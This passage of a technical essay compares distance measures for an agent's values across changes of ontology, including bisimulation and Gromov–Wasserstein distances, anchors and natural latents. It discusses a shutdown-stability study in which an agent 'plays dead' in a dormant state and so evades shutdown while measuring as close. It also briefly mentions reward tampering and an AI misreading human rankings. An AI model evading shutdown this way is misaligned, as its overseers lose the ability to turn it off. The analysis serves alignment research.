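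When a value lapses, the distance depends on the convention for handling the lapse. In the example of the soul, if we drop the soul and rescale, the distance between the man's old and new values is 0.7. If we drop it without rescaling, his old values for the four outcomes are 0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0, and the largest difference from his new values is 0.8. If we compare only his preference for comfort over discomfort, which he has kept, the distance is 0.

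Rescaling can also make a minor value dominant, as comfort goes from a fifth of his old utility to all of his new utility. A commenter on *Ontological Crisis in Humans* describes an extreme case in which a believer cares first about God's displeasure and considers anything else only to break ties. If the believer stops believing in God, the considerations that used to break ties decide every choice.

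If the lapsed value was the agent's only one, as for the agent looking for the sister, the old function is 0 everywhere and its correlation with any other function is undefined. If we set the correlation to 0 by convention, the Pearson distance to every new set of values is about 0.71. If we leave the old function at 0, the distance based on ranges is always 0.5. Under either measure, an agent that starts reuniting other families has moved as far as one that starts robbing them.

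This convention is unnecessary if the missing object stays in the ontology as an unlikely possibility. Suppose the man still gives souls a 1% chance of existing. Their weight in his decisions falls from 0.8 to 0.008, below the 0.2 for comfort, but he can still rank worlds in which souls exist. If he ranks them as he did before, the distance over those worlds is 0. The believer who put God above everything else would still obey, because for that person any chance of God's displeasure outweighs all other considerations. But this comparison works only if the new ontology can represent the old object, and a model of particles and fields may have no way to describe a world with souls.

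## Comparing two worlds without a translation

Every comparison so far has needed either a map between the old and new ontologies or items that they share, such as preserved outcomes or percepts. Two distances from mathematics and computer science can be computed without being given either. To compute them, one finds the matching of states that makes two complete worlds look most alike, then measures the difference that remains.

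### Bisimulation distance

Bisimulation distance applies to Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent's surroundings in reinforcement learning. Each consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, rewards and a discount factor. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to states that are also bisimilar. De Blanc's criterion also drew on bisimulation but left out rewards.

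Exact bisimilarity is fragile, because a reward of 0.99 in place of 1 destroys it. Ferns and colleagues replaced it in 2004 with a distance between states of one process, and later work, including a 2016 paper by Song and colleagues, extended this to pairs of processes. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, use the extended version to ask whether an AI that lets people shut it down in one setting would also do so in a similar one. They define the distance between a state s₁ of the first process and a state s₂ of the second as

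d(s₁, s₂) = maxₐ { c_R |R₁(s₁, a) − R₂(s₂, a)| + c_T W(P₁(s₁, a), P₂(s₂, a)) }

The first term is the difference in immediate reward if the agent takes action a in both states. In the second term, P₁ and P₂ are the distributions over next states, and W is the Wasserstein distance between them. If we picture each distribution as a pile of sand, W is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where moving a grain takes work equal to the distance d between its old and new states. The definition of d therefore refers to d itself, but it has exactly one solution because c_T is below 1. If we start from any guess for d and apply the formula repeatedly, each round multiplies the error by at most c_T.

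The weights c_R and c_T are positive and add up to 1. A larger c_T gives more importance to what happens later.

To get from states to whole processes, one uses the Hausdorff distance. For each state of either process, find the nearest state in the other process. The largest of these nearest distances is the distance between the processes:

d_H = max { max over s₁ of min over s₂ of d(s₁, s₂), max over s₂ of min over s₁ of d(s₁, s₂) }

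Gunter and colleagues state that d_H is a pseudometric. Their printed proof of the triangle inequality mistakenly replaces the minimum of a sum with the sum of two separate minimums, which can be smaller, but the result still holds. From any state in the first process, one can go to the nearest state in a third process, and from there to the nearest state in the second. Neither step can be longer than the Hausdorff distance between the two processes it connects.

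That argument needs a triangle inequality for states of three different processes. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that d can't be a pseudometric in the usual sense, because its two arguments belong to different sets, and proves three properties to replace the usual ones. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, list them as symmetry, a triangle inequality across processes, and a bound for identical spaces. They use these properties to put an upper bound on how much an agent can lose when it carries a policy from one process to another.

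### The corridor again

Suppose the old agent earns 1 for each step it spends at the right end of de Blanc's four-square corridor and nothing elsewhere. The new corridor has five squares, and the new agent still wants the right end. Let both weights be ½. All moves are certain, so W is the distance between the squares the two agents move to.

Let x be the distance between the old right end and the new square one step short of the right end. Their rewards differ by 1, which contributes ½ to x. If both agents then step left and right again, they return to the same pair of squares two steps later, so x = ½ + ¼x, which gives x = 2/3. Three moves to the right lead from the two left ends to this pair, with no difference in reward on the way, so the distance between the left ends is (½)³ × 2/3 = 1/12. Every other square has a closer counterpart, which is the square the same number of steps from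 the right end. The distance between the two processes is therefore 1/12, or about 0.08.

The table compares the old agent with several possible successors in the longer corridor.

| What the new agent earns | Distance, c_T = 0.5 | Distance, c_T = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the right end | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| 1 one square short of the right end | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1 at the left end | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Nothing anywhere | 1.00 | 1.00 |
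| 2 at the right end | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The agent that kept its goal is the closest, and we didn't have to specify which new square corresponds to which old one. A threshold of 0.4 would accept this agent with either weight and reject the others.

Oddly, an agent that has stopped caring about anything comes out further from the old agent than one that wants the opposite end of the corridor. The old right end and the new left end both give a reward, so they differ only after the first move. In the corridor without rewards, no square resembles the old right end. The matching therefore depends on the new values, which a rule for thresholds was supposed to avoid.

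The formula also counts stopping one square short as just as large a change as going to the other end. It uses the action that separates the two agents most, even if neither would choose it. If both keep pressing right, the new agent overshoots its favourite square and permanently loses its reward.

Bisimulation distance handles refinement well. If one square splits into eight with the same behavior and rewards, each is at distance 0 from the original, so the distance between the processes stays 0. The distance also takes account of new states, which a comparison of preserved outcomes leaves out. Suppose the new corridor comes with a sealed room that the agent can neither enter nor leave, where every step would give a reward of 10. When c_T is 0.5, the nearest old state is 9.5 away, so this one room determines the distance between the processes, however little it matters in practice.

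The distance is slow to compute. In the worst case, the time grows with |S₁|²|S₂|²(|S₁| + |S₂|), where |S₁| and |S₂| are the numbers of states. For two processes with 1,000 states each, this expression equals 2 × 10¹⁵ for each action, ignoring smaller factors. If every move has a certain outcome, the corresponding figure is a million.

### The unit of reward

The worst result is in the last row of the table. An agent that earns 2 at the right end is as far from the old agent as one with no preferences, even though it has exactly the same preferences as one that earns 1, because changing the scale of rewards doesn't change preferences. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their distance misses the connection between systems that differ only in the scale of reward. They suggest multiplying the first reward function by h and the second by 1 − h, and choosing the h between 0 and 1 that brings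 the processes closest together. If the second agent's rewards are twice the first's, h = 2/3 makes the scaled rewards equal.

They also warn that the method may break down if the best h is 0 or 1. For example, in a world with one state and one button, suppose the first agent earns 1 for pressing the button, the second loses 2, and both get 0 for leaving it alone. The distance is h + 2(1 − h), or 2 − h, which is smallest as h approaches 1. At that point the second agent's rewards no longer count, and the result, 1, is only the first agent's distance from indifference.

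An agent that is indifferent to the button has a reward of 0 for everything, so its distance from the first agent is h, which we can make as small as we like. The same is true of its distance from the second agent. Two agents with opposite preferences are then 1 apart, although each is at distance 0 from the indifferent one, so the triangle inequality fails. A chain of small steps through indifference could therefore reverse an agent's values even though the measured distances add up to 0.

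Rescaling doesn't remove the effect of added constants either. Adding 5 to every reward in a process doesn't change the agent's preferences, but with both weights at ½ it puts every state at a distance of 5 from its original version. One would have to remove constants and shaping first, as the distances between reward functions do, and then compare the results across processes.

### States that are close but not the same

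If the bisimulation distance between two states is small, the best total rewards an agent can expect from them are also close, differing by at most a constant times that distance. Gunter and colleagues prove a related result about shutdown. Suppose that every policy within ε of the best one reaches shutdown in at most N steps on average. In any sufficiently close process, every policy within ε/2 of the best then reaches it in at most N + 1 steps on average, provided that no other state is too close to shutdown.

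They show why the proviso is needed with an agent that "plays dead". The agent can never leave the shutdown state, so they add a dormant state that it has a small chance of escaping at each step, and they redirect every path that led to shutdown to this new state. Suppose the chance of escape is 1 in 1,000, the agent earns 0.001 per step for trying to escape, all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and c_T is 0.9. The dormant state is then at most about 0.01 from the shutdown state, yet the agent never shuts down and is active again after about a thousand steps.

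Someone who cares about shutdown for its own sake would call these two states opposites. The distance between them is small because it depends on rewards and on where actions lead, and it discounts late differences. If an ontology change replaced "off" with "dormant" throughout, an agent's values could move from one to the other while the measured change stayed under almost any threshold.

### Gromov–Wasserstein distance

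Facundo Mémoli's Gromov–Wasserstein distance needs no shared actions or rewards. It compares two sets of points using only the distances between points within each set and the weight of each point. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents that each have three states in a line. The states may look nothing alike, but the distances between states are the same in both lines.

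Let X and Y be the two sets, with distances d_X and d_Y. A coupling u says how much of the weight of each point x goes to each point y, and it must use up all the weight on both sides. The squared distance is

GW² = min over u of Σ |d_X(x, x′) − d_Y(y, y′)|² u(x, y) u(x′, y′)

where the sum runs over all pairs of points x, x′ in X and y, y′ in Y. The formula never subtracts a point of one set from a point of the other. It subtracts a distance in one set from a distance in the other.

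For example, let X be three squares at positions 0, 1 and 2, and Y three rooms along a street at positions 0, 1 and 3. Each point has a weight of 1/3. The distances within X are 1, 1 and 2, and those within Y are 1, 2 and 3. For equally weighted points on lines, the best coupling pairs them one to one, so there are six possible pairings. How well a pairing matches the distances depends only on which room is paired with the middle square.

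| Room paired with the middle square | Squared gaps for the three pairs | Resulting distance |
|---|---|---|
| At 0 | 0 + 0 + 4 | 0.94 |
| At 1 | 0 + 1 + 1 | 0.67 |
| At 3 | 1 + 1 + 4 | 1.15 |

Each pair of points appears twice in the sum, each time with a weight of 1/9, so the best pairing gives GW² = 2 × 2/9 and a distance of 0.67. Two pairings achieve this, one that keeps the squares in order along the street and one that reverses them.

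The result depends on the units of distance. If an agent learns to divide each step into two, the three squares lie at 0, 2 and 4 in the new steps, and the distance between the old corridor and its new description is 1.15. If both are measured in metres, the distance is 0. As with rewards, one has to fix the scale first, perhaps by dividing by the longest distance in each set.

*k-Nearest Neighbors in Gromov–Wasserstein Space* (2026) states that finding the best coupling is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. It also describes the distance as a metric on classes of spaces that differ only in the names of their points, with a distance of 0 between any two spaces in the same class.

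### Imitating a different body

*Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) uses this distance to train one simulated robot to imitate another with a different body. For each robot, a point is a state paired with an action, weighted by how often the robot's policy visits it. The learner runs its policy, computes the best coupling between its trajectory and a single demonstration by the expert, and receives a reward for each point it visited. The reward is higher the more closely that point's distances to the rest of the trajectory match the corresponding distances in the expert's. Ordinary reinforcement learning then improves the policy, without any reward from the task itself.

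They tried three pairs of tasks. In the first, the learner had to cross a mirror image of the expert's maze, and it took the best route. In the second, the expert swung up a pendulum, which is a task with three dimensions, and the learner balanced a pole on a moving cart, which has five. The learner again found the best behaviour. In the third, a two-legged walker imitated a running cheetah. Depending on the random seed used to start training, the walker learned to move either forward like the cheetah or backward.

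The paper's theorem allows for this. Suppose distance-preserving maps take the expert's states and actions to the learner's, and corresponding points have the same rewards, transitions and starting probabilities. Then a learner's policy that minimises the Gromov–Wasserstein distance to the expert's best policy is isometric to a best policy for the learner, meaning that some distance-preserving map carries one into the other. In the maze, every policy isometric to a best one is also a best one. For the walker, running backward is isometric to running forward but earns less. Fickinger and colleagues suggest training with several seeds to find the right policy, but the distance can't identify it, so someone has to recognise it by other means.

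The distance also ignores the order of events. An agent that crosses a corridor from left to right and one that crosses from right to left visit the same squares equally often. Zhu and colleagues describe methods for ordinary transport problems that only match moments at similar points in two trajectories. Applying that restriction here would take order into account, but it would still allow left and right to be swapped.

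These measures compare what agents do, which is an imperfect guide to what they want. An agent that loves the right end of a corridor and one that fears the left end may both walk right and stay there, so the distance between their behaviours is 0. Conversely, an agent whose legs have failed may stop moving even though its preferences are unchanged. Zhu and colleagues discuss a proposal by Ali Baheri to measure how much an expert's behaviour leaves undetermined about its reward function. The proposal represents every reward function that explains the behaviour as a probability distribution and averages the Wasserstein distances between them. This average resembles the spread among admissible translations in Colthurst's problem. Zhu and colleagues caution that it depends on the chosen representation and that reward shaping can change it.

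### Adding utilities

To compare preferences, we can attach each point's utility to the point. Vayer, Chapel and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Transport for structured data with application on graphs*, introduced a version of the distance, called fused Gromov–Wasserstein, for points that carry features such as labels or measurements. With utilities U and V as the features, its square is

min over u of Σ [(1 − α)|U(x) − V(y)|² + α|d_X(x, x′) − d_Y(y, y′)|²] u(x, y) u(x′, y′)

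where α, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of structure. As *A contribution to Optimal Transport on incomparable spaces* (2020) explains, only the features count as α goes to 0 and only the structure as it goes to 1. For graphs whose points have equal weight, the distance is 0 exactly when a one-to-one map preserves both.

An agent in a corridor of three squares used to want the right end, so U = (0, 0, 1), and now wants the middle, so V = (0, 1, 0). With α = ½, if we match each square with itself, the utilities disagree on two squares and the squared distance is ½ × 2/3, or about 0.33. If we match the old right end with the new middle and the old middle with the new right end, the utilities agree and only the structure differs, so the squared distance is ½ × 4/9, or about 0.22. No other matching gives a smaller value, so the distance is the square root of this, about 0.47.

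Now suppose the agent wants the left end, so V = (1, 0, 0). Matching the corridor with its mirror image makes the utilities agree on every square and preserves every distance between squares, so the fused distance is 0 for any α. An agent with the opposite goal may therefore pass a test based on this distance, while an agent whose goal has moved by one square fails it.

### The mirror

Changing the formula would not help as long as the distance ignores the names of states. Let σ be a symmetry of a world, a rearrangement of its states that preserves all the structure we have chosen to record. An agent with utility U and an agent with utility U∘σ then live in worlds that are identical except for the names of the states, so the distance between them must be 0, however strongly their goals conflict. De Blanc had a good reason to want his map to depend only on structure, since names can change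 with the ontology, but this makes U and U∘σ count as the same goal.

More goals merge in a more symmetric world. A corridor has one reflection, so goals merge in pairs. In a ring of 12 identical rooms, rotations carry any room into any other, so two agents that want to be in different rooms are at distance 0 from each other.

The error matters when a method transfers preferences between tasks. *PEARL* (2023) reuses human judgements about a robot's behaviour. People say which of two trajectories they prefer on one task, and the method aligns these trajectories with those of a new task by Gromov–Wasserstein distance and copies the judgements over, giving more weight to closer matches. Suppose people prefer a trajectory ending at the right of a corridor to one ending at the left, and the new task also has one trajectory of each kind. Both ways of pairing the trajectories across tasks preserve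 the distance between the two trajectories within each task, so both give a Gromov–Wasserstein distance of 0, even though one reverses the preference.

The tasks in *PEARL* share an action space, but that alone doesn't rule out a reflection, because the Gromov–Wasserstein formula never compares an action in one task with an action in the other. *PrefO2O* (2026), which aims to transfer preferences between robots with different bodies, aligns the tasks in a representation learned from both, rather than by their raw states and actions. Whether that alignment can still be a reflection depends on whether the representation distinguishes left from right.

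### Anchors

To tell a goal from its mirror image, we need something that the reflection changes, such as fixed action labels. In the bisimulation table, the agent that wanted the left end was 0.50 away with c_T = 0.5, because "right" meant the same movement in both corridors. If someone swapped left and right when wiring up the new agent and nobody noticed, the two results would be reversed, with the agent that wanted the left end 0.08 away and the one that still wanted the right end 0.50 away.

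Sensor readings can serve the same purpose. De Blanc's agent could see which end it was at, and we can add the reading to each point as another feature. The result depends on how much weight we give the readings. In the corridor of three squares, suppose the penalty for matching two squares is the squared gap in their utilities, plus w if their readings differ. We can ignore the structural term because both matchings below preserve the structure. Matching each square with itself gives an average penalty of 2/3, because the utilities disagree at the two ends. The reflection gives 2w/3, because the readings disagree there. If w is 0.1, the reflection has the lower penalty, so the squared distance is only about 0.07 and the distance is about 0.26. We would then be treating a reversal of values as a slight fault in the sensors.

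A larger w would prevent this, but the size needed depends on the unit of utility. If utilities run from 0 to 10, w must be at least 100. It is safer to find the matching from structure and sensor readings alone, as de Blanc did, and compare utilities only afterwards. The agents that want opposite ends then differ by the full range of utility, as they should.

Known matching points can be used to compare two worlds even without shared sensors or actions. *Keypoint-Guided Optimal Transport* (2023) has a person mark a few pairs of points that belong together. The method keeps those pairs matched and matches the remaining points by their relation to the marked ones. It also works with Gromov–Wasserstein distances. Zhu and colleagues recommend it for imitation between agents with different bodies when some such pairs are available.

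A few matched pairs can remove the ambiguity if they are the right ones. In a corridor of five squares, matching the old left end with the new left end excludes the reflection. Matching the old middle square with the new one does not, because the reflection leaves the middle where it is. In the ring of 12 rooms, one matched room excludes the rotations but leaves a reflection through that room, so the rooms on either side of it remain interchangeable. A second matched room excludes that reflection too, unless it is directly opposite the first.

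An anchor is a small piece of translation, so whoever supplies it must not choose it to suit the new values. For some values, structure cannot replace an anchor. The diamond and the glass in the sealed box had the same transitions and the same readings, so a distance can distinguish an agent that wants the diamond from one that wants the glass only if at least one of the two objects is matched across the change. Structure determines a value's pattern, such as one favourite square at the end of a row, but anchors are needed to determine what the value is about.

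## Natural latents and the concepts guaranteed to carry over

An anchor fixes what a value is about, but someone has to supply the anchor. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask which concepts are guaranteed to have a counterpart in another agent's ontology, whatever that ontology is. They have in mind humans and AIs, or an old scientific theory and its successor, but their answer applies equally to one agent before and after its concepts change.

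Each agent explains observable variables, such as thermometer readings, by latent variables, or latents, which it does not observe directly. Both agents give the same probability to every combination of observations, but one might explain the readings by a fluid called caloric and the other by moving particles. As the philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued, two models can make all the same predictions and have very different internal structures, so agreement on predictions doesn't usually provide a translation between the agents' latents. Wentworth and Lorell show that for some latents this agreement is enough to guarantee a translation.

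### Mediation and redundancy

Divide the observables into two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as the state of the air at each end of a room. A latent Λ can be related to them in two ways:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so anyone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one part from the other.
- Redundancy: each part alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A latent with both properties is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a room. Small samples from either end of the room give almost the same, very precise estimate of the temperature, so the temperature is redundant. Chaotic motion scrambles everything else, so someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing about the molecules at one end by examining those at the other. A quantity can also be a natural latent between two times if the system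 conserves it and scrambles the rest. If someone keeps stirring a cup of tea, the amount of sugar in it is a natural latent between the cup's state now and its state in ten minutes.

A latent can have only one of the two properties, mediation and redundancy. The bias of a coin mediates between two flips but isn't redundant, because a single flip doesn't reveal it. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, but the patches may also share the lighting, so knowing the colour may not make them independent.

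### The translation theorem

Let Λ₀ be the old agent's latent and Λ₁ the new agent's. By Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem, if Λ₁ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ₀ is redundant across them, then Λ₁ determines Λ₀. Intuitively, Λ₀ is information that X₁ and X₂ share, and all such information has to pass through Λ₁.

The original proof uses diagrams, but a short calculation is enough for two observables. For a fixed value of Λ₁, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. If f₁(X₁) equals v with probability p, then both equal v with probability p, because f₂(X₂) always equals f₁(X₁). By independence, that probability is also p². Therefore p = p², so p is 0 or 1, and each value of Λ₁ allows only one value of Λ₀.

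Suppose the old agent knows only that both latents mediate and that the predictions agree, and it wants a guarantee that its latent Λ₀ will be a function of the new agent's latent. If Λ₀ is natural, it is redundant, and the first theorem therefore provides the guarantee.

Only natural latents are guaranteed to carry over. X₁ is itself a mediator between X₁ and X₂, because someone who already knows X₁ can't learn anything more about it from X₂. X₂ is a mediator for the same reason. The new agent might therefore use either one as its latent, so Λ₀ is guaranteed to carry over only if it is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. Other concepts may also carry over, depending on which latents the new agent uses.

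If both agents' latents are natural, each determines the other. The shared observables then fix which concepts correspond. If two agents predict the same readings from the same thermometers, one agent's "warm" can't correspond to the other's "cold", even if their models are otherwise mirror images.

### An approximate version with coins

Exact redundancy is rare, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. It measures uncertainty by entropy, in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. H(A | B) is the average entropy that A still has for someone who knows B. Let ε_med be the information that X₁ and X₂ still share given Λ₁, and let ε_red be the larger of H(Λ₀ | X₁) and H(Λ₀ | X₂). Then

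H(Λ₀ | Λ₁) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

In one example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which shows which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch determines its own median, and the second batch nearly determines the first batch's median, leaving 0.058 bits of entropy. Most of that entropy comes from coins so close to fair that the two batches may have different medians.

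The theorem implies that the bias determines the first median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Because one of the two redundancy errors is 0, the bound tightens to 0.058 bits. The true value is about 0.041 bits.

### A bound on the distance

We can derive a bound on the distance between preferences from Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, though they don't discuss such distances. Suppose the old utility U depends only on a natural latent Λ₀. Then Λ₀ = g(Λ₁) for some function g, so U(g(Λ₁)) is a function of the new agent's variables. We can subtract it from the new utility V, because both now have the same domain.

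Suppose the old agent values a warm room at 1 and a cold one at 0. The new agent describes the air by the energy of its particles and by its humidity. It gives 1 to energetic dry air, 0.8 to energetic humid air and 0 to the rest. The thermometer readings match "warm" with "energetic", so the largest gap between the translated utility and the new one is 0.2. Nobody had to choose the translation, and the new values didn't influence it. But the translated utility is flat wherever the old concept made no distinction, like the staircase in Colthurst's example. The theorem doesn't settle whether an agent that has just learned about humidity should be indifferent to it.

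In the approximate case, the new agent can only guess Λ₀ from Λ₁. If H(Λ₀ | Λ₁) is at most h bits, the best guess is wrong with probability at most h/2. Suppose first that Λ₀ has two possible values, and let e be the probability that the more likely one is wrong, given a particular value of Λ₁. The entropy rises from 0 at e = 0 to 1 bit at e = 1/2, and its curve lies above the straight line between those points, so it is at least 2e. The same inequality holds for latents with more values. Averaging over Λ₁ gives the bound.

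A wrong guess changes the utility by at most its whole range, so

average error in U ≤ (h/2) × (max U − min U)

If h is 0.1, the average error is at most 5% of the range.

The table applies this to Carol's coin. A longer batch makes the median more redundant, and for large batches, quadrupling the number of flips roughly halves the entropy. The last column shows how often someone who knew the bias would actually guess the median wrong.

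| Flips per batch | Entropy of first median given second batch | Bound on wrong guesses | Actual wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 bits | 46% | 25% |
| 100 | 0.18 bits | 9% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.058 bits | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.018 bits | 0.9% | 0.4% |

The bound limits how small the threshold can be. Suppose the range is set to 1, h is 0.1, and V's average distance from the translated utility is 0.02. By the triangle inequality, its distance from the old utility could be up to 0.07. With a threshold of 0.03, even a measured distance of 0 wouldn't prove that V was close enough, because the translation error alone could be 0.05. We therefore can't show that V meets a threshold below h/2 unless we know that the real translation error is smaller than the bound, as it is for the coin.

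The bound limits the average error but not the largest error, which can be as large as the whole range however small h is. The average also weights errors by how likely each situation was when the agents learned their models, and an agent can change those probabilities by acting on its utilities. If Carol switched to coins that she knew to be fair, she could learn nothing about the median from the bias, and her guesses would be wrong half the time.

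Errors can also add up when a utility depends on several concepts. With ten concepts at 0.1 bits each, the total entropy is up to 1 bit, and the chance of getting at least one concept wrong may be as high as 50%. If the utility is a sum in which each concept accounts for a tenth of the range, the average error is at most 5% of the range. The bound rises to 50% if a single wrong concept can change the utility by the whole range, as when a good meal contains poison.

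### When predictions change

An agent usually changes its concepts because it has learned something, which usually changes its predictions too. De Blanc's agent, for example, expects to cross its corridor in three moves until it discovers the fifth square. This change in predictions seems to violate the assumption that both models agree on the observables.

According to a reply in the comments on the forum post *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, the agents need to agree only about some parts of the world. They can learn from different sources and disagree about everything else. Wentworth and Lorell apply this to physics. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and the new theory's latents explain all the interactions between those parts, then any latent that was natural over them carries over. Someone working with the old theory can check whether a latent is natural without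 knowing what theory will come next.

The guarantee weakens if the old and new agents disagree about the chosen parts. Suppose the old agent was certain that both ends of a room are always equally warm. The new agent knows about open windows and expects the ends to differ 10% of the time, whichever end it looks at first. "Warm" now has two possible translations, one for each end. If we translate it as warm at the first end, knowing the state of the second end leaves 0.47 bits of entropy about the first, and the bound on wrong guesses is 23%. A new agent that used the state of the second end as its latent would guess wrongly 10% of the time.

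The agents must also divide the observables in the same way. In Carol's example, the flips leave 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median when divided into two batches of 1,000, but two single flips leave 0.92 bits. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree on some division. *Condensation*, a review of a related theory, points out that splitting observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame on them. A change of ontology may change that frame too.

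### Values that depend on something else

A natural latent doesn't always exist. Two observables X₁ and X₂ have an exact one only if they are independent given some quantity f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) that either one determines on its own. If every state of X₁ can occur with every state of X₂, that quantity must be constant, because otherwise f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) would sometimes differ. In that case, an exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent, and it carries no information about them.

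Even where natural latents exist, people may care about facts they don't capture. A natural latent is information that appears in more than one place, which excludes facts that leave only one trace or none, such as whether the sealed box in the section on de Blanc holds a diamond or glass. The theorem doesn't guarantee that values that depend on such facts can be translated.

Values about other minds raise a harder problem. A friend's face and voice both show whether she seems happy, so seeming happy may be a natural latent between them. If she is good at hiding sadness, both signs will mislead in the same way. The theorem then guarantees a translation of her apparent happiness, but her friends care about how she actually feels. A commenter on *Why Care About Natural Latents?* raises a similar worry, asking whether the method works only if the latents that make X₁ and X₂ independent are all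 one cares about. The commenter compares this to familiar problems of deception and agents that tamper with their own reward.

### The pointers problem

*The Pointers Problem*, an earlier forum essay, explains why latents matter for values. The inputs to human values are latents, things like trees, cars and other people that we infer from sense data. These inputs aren't complete physical states, since people valued such things before anyone knew about quantum fields, and they aren't estimates either, as the example of the friend who hides her sadness shows. The pointers problem is to find which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latents someone's values depend on.

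The essay gives an example of an AI that ignores this. The AI asks people to rank possible worlds based on pictures of them. People rank a world low if they notice mass graves in its news broadcasts, but they don't notice genocides that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that people want genocides to stay out of the news.

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* presents the theorem as a partial answer because it shows when a latent in one mind must correspond to a latent in another. But *The Pointers Problem* also asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts if there are no ghosts, and the theorem can give an odd result in that case.

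Suppose a woman hears creaks in her attic and her cellar on the same nights, and thinks a ghost is visiting. In her model, the creaks in the two places are independent given whether the ghost is there, and a creak in either place is enough to show that it is. The ghost's presence is therefore a natural latent. She later learns that the wind causes the creaks. Her predictions about them don't change, so the theorem applies, and "the ghost is here" corresponds to "it is windy".

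If she used to enjoy the visits, the translated utility gives 1 to windy nights and 0 to calm ones. She now sleeps better on calm nights and prefers them, so the distance is 1. But she may never have liked wind, and may still think a friendly ghost would be good company. The translation is statistically perfect, but it preserves only when the ghost came and loses what she thought it was. *The Pointers Problem* acknowledges that some concepts, such as ghosts, probably have no counterpart in the world. A match between latents can't by itself show which concepts these are.

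### Many concepts at once

The theorem deals with one latent and a few observables. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* says that everyday concepts such as cars, trees and orangeness will need more complicated structures made of several latents.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) organises many latents at different levels of generality. *Condensation* explains it with an information desk that keeps its answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor has several questions, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them, and the aim is to keep the total amount of text fetched as small as possible. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so the best arrangement puts that material in one notebook tagged with both subjects. If each subject's notebook had its own copy, the clerk would fetch the same material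 twice for a visitor who asked about both. Putting everything into a single notebook would mean fetching unneeded text whenever a visitor had only one question.

The notebooks correspond to latents, and the questions correspond to the variables those latents explain. A condensation is perfect if, for every set of questions, the clerk fetches no more information than the answers contain. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* states the main result for this case. If two agents have perfect condensations of the same data, each latent, combined with the more general latents above it, determines the corresponding combination in the other agent's model. The summary derives the agreement between two natural latents as a special case.

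A utility that depends on concepts at several levels can therefore also carry over. The conditions are strict, though, because each variable that a latent helps to explain must be enough on its own to determine that latent. The summary's example has 36 points in four clusters, which form two groups. A single point locates the centre of its cluster fairly well but not exactly, so the condensation is good but not perfect.

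Sometimes two good models of the same thing don't match concept for concept. *Research Directions in Condensation*, a survey of open problems, discusses a random walk, in which each step goes up or down with equal probability. One model might describe the walk by its position at the midpoint, then at points within each half, and so on. Another might divide the walk at different points. Each variable in one model corresponds to a few variables in the other.

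Suppose the walk has 1,000 steps and the old agent's utility depends on the position at step 500. If the new agent records the positions at steps 400 and 600, the best estimate of the old variable is their average, which is typically off by about 7 steps. Recording the positions at steps 490 and 510 instead reduces the error to about 2. We can still measure a distance, but its lowest possible value depends on which positions the new agent happens to record. The survey includes a call for better analysis of this example, and of models of magnets whose patterns look similar at every scale.

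### Whether concepts converge

A theorem about natural latents doesn't show that most concepts are natural. Wentworth and Lorell think that human and artificial minds converge on many of the same concepts, and they cite evidence from both. Babies learn a word from a few examples, so they must already have narrowed down what it could mean. Researchers find human-interpretable concepts inside neural networks. They have also successfully grafted and merged different networks, which suggests that the networks represent things in similar ways.

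*Elementary Condensation* describes Eisenstat's claim as roughly that there is a right answer to what the concepts in a set of data are. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which also uses information theory to study concepts, is more cautious. It notes that people on different continents form similar concepts without coordinating, but that concepts have repeatedly changed their boundaries, and even their identities, in the history of inquiry.

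Shared training data could explain equally well why neural networks converge. Image models learn from photographs that people chose to take, and language models learn from what people wrote about the same things. Many networks are also biased towards similar simple solutions. Their agreement may therefore reflect how people divide the world rather than how any capable agent would. A network trained only on simulations of galaxies or protein folding might form concepts that match no human word, and adding such data to a larger collection would not guarantee a single ontology.

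Physics uses different concepts at different scales, and the connections between them aren't always smooth. Ray optics, for example, is the limit of wave optics for very short wavelengths, but it predicts infinite brightness where rays come to a focus. Real light forms fine patterns there that rays can't describe. Even temperature depends on a choice of which details of a gas to ignore. Defenders of convergence answer that the physics of the gas largely determines this choice, because the gas's chaotic motion soon destroys usable information about everything except a few quantities such as energy, for any observer. That is a good argument for gases in equilibrium, but it doesn't show that concepts like friendship or fairness are natural.

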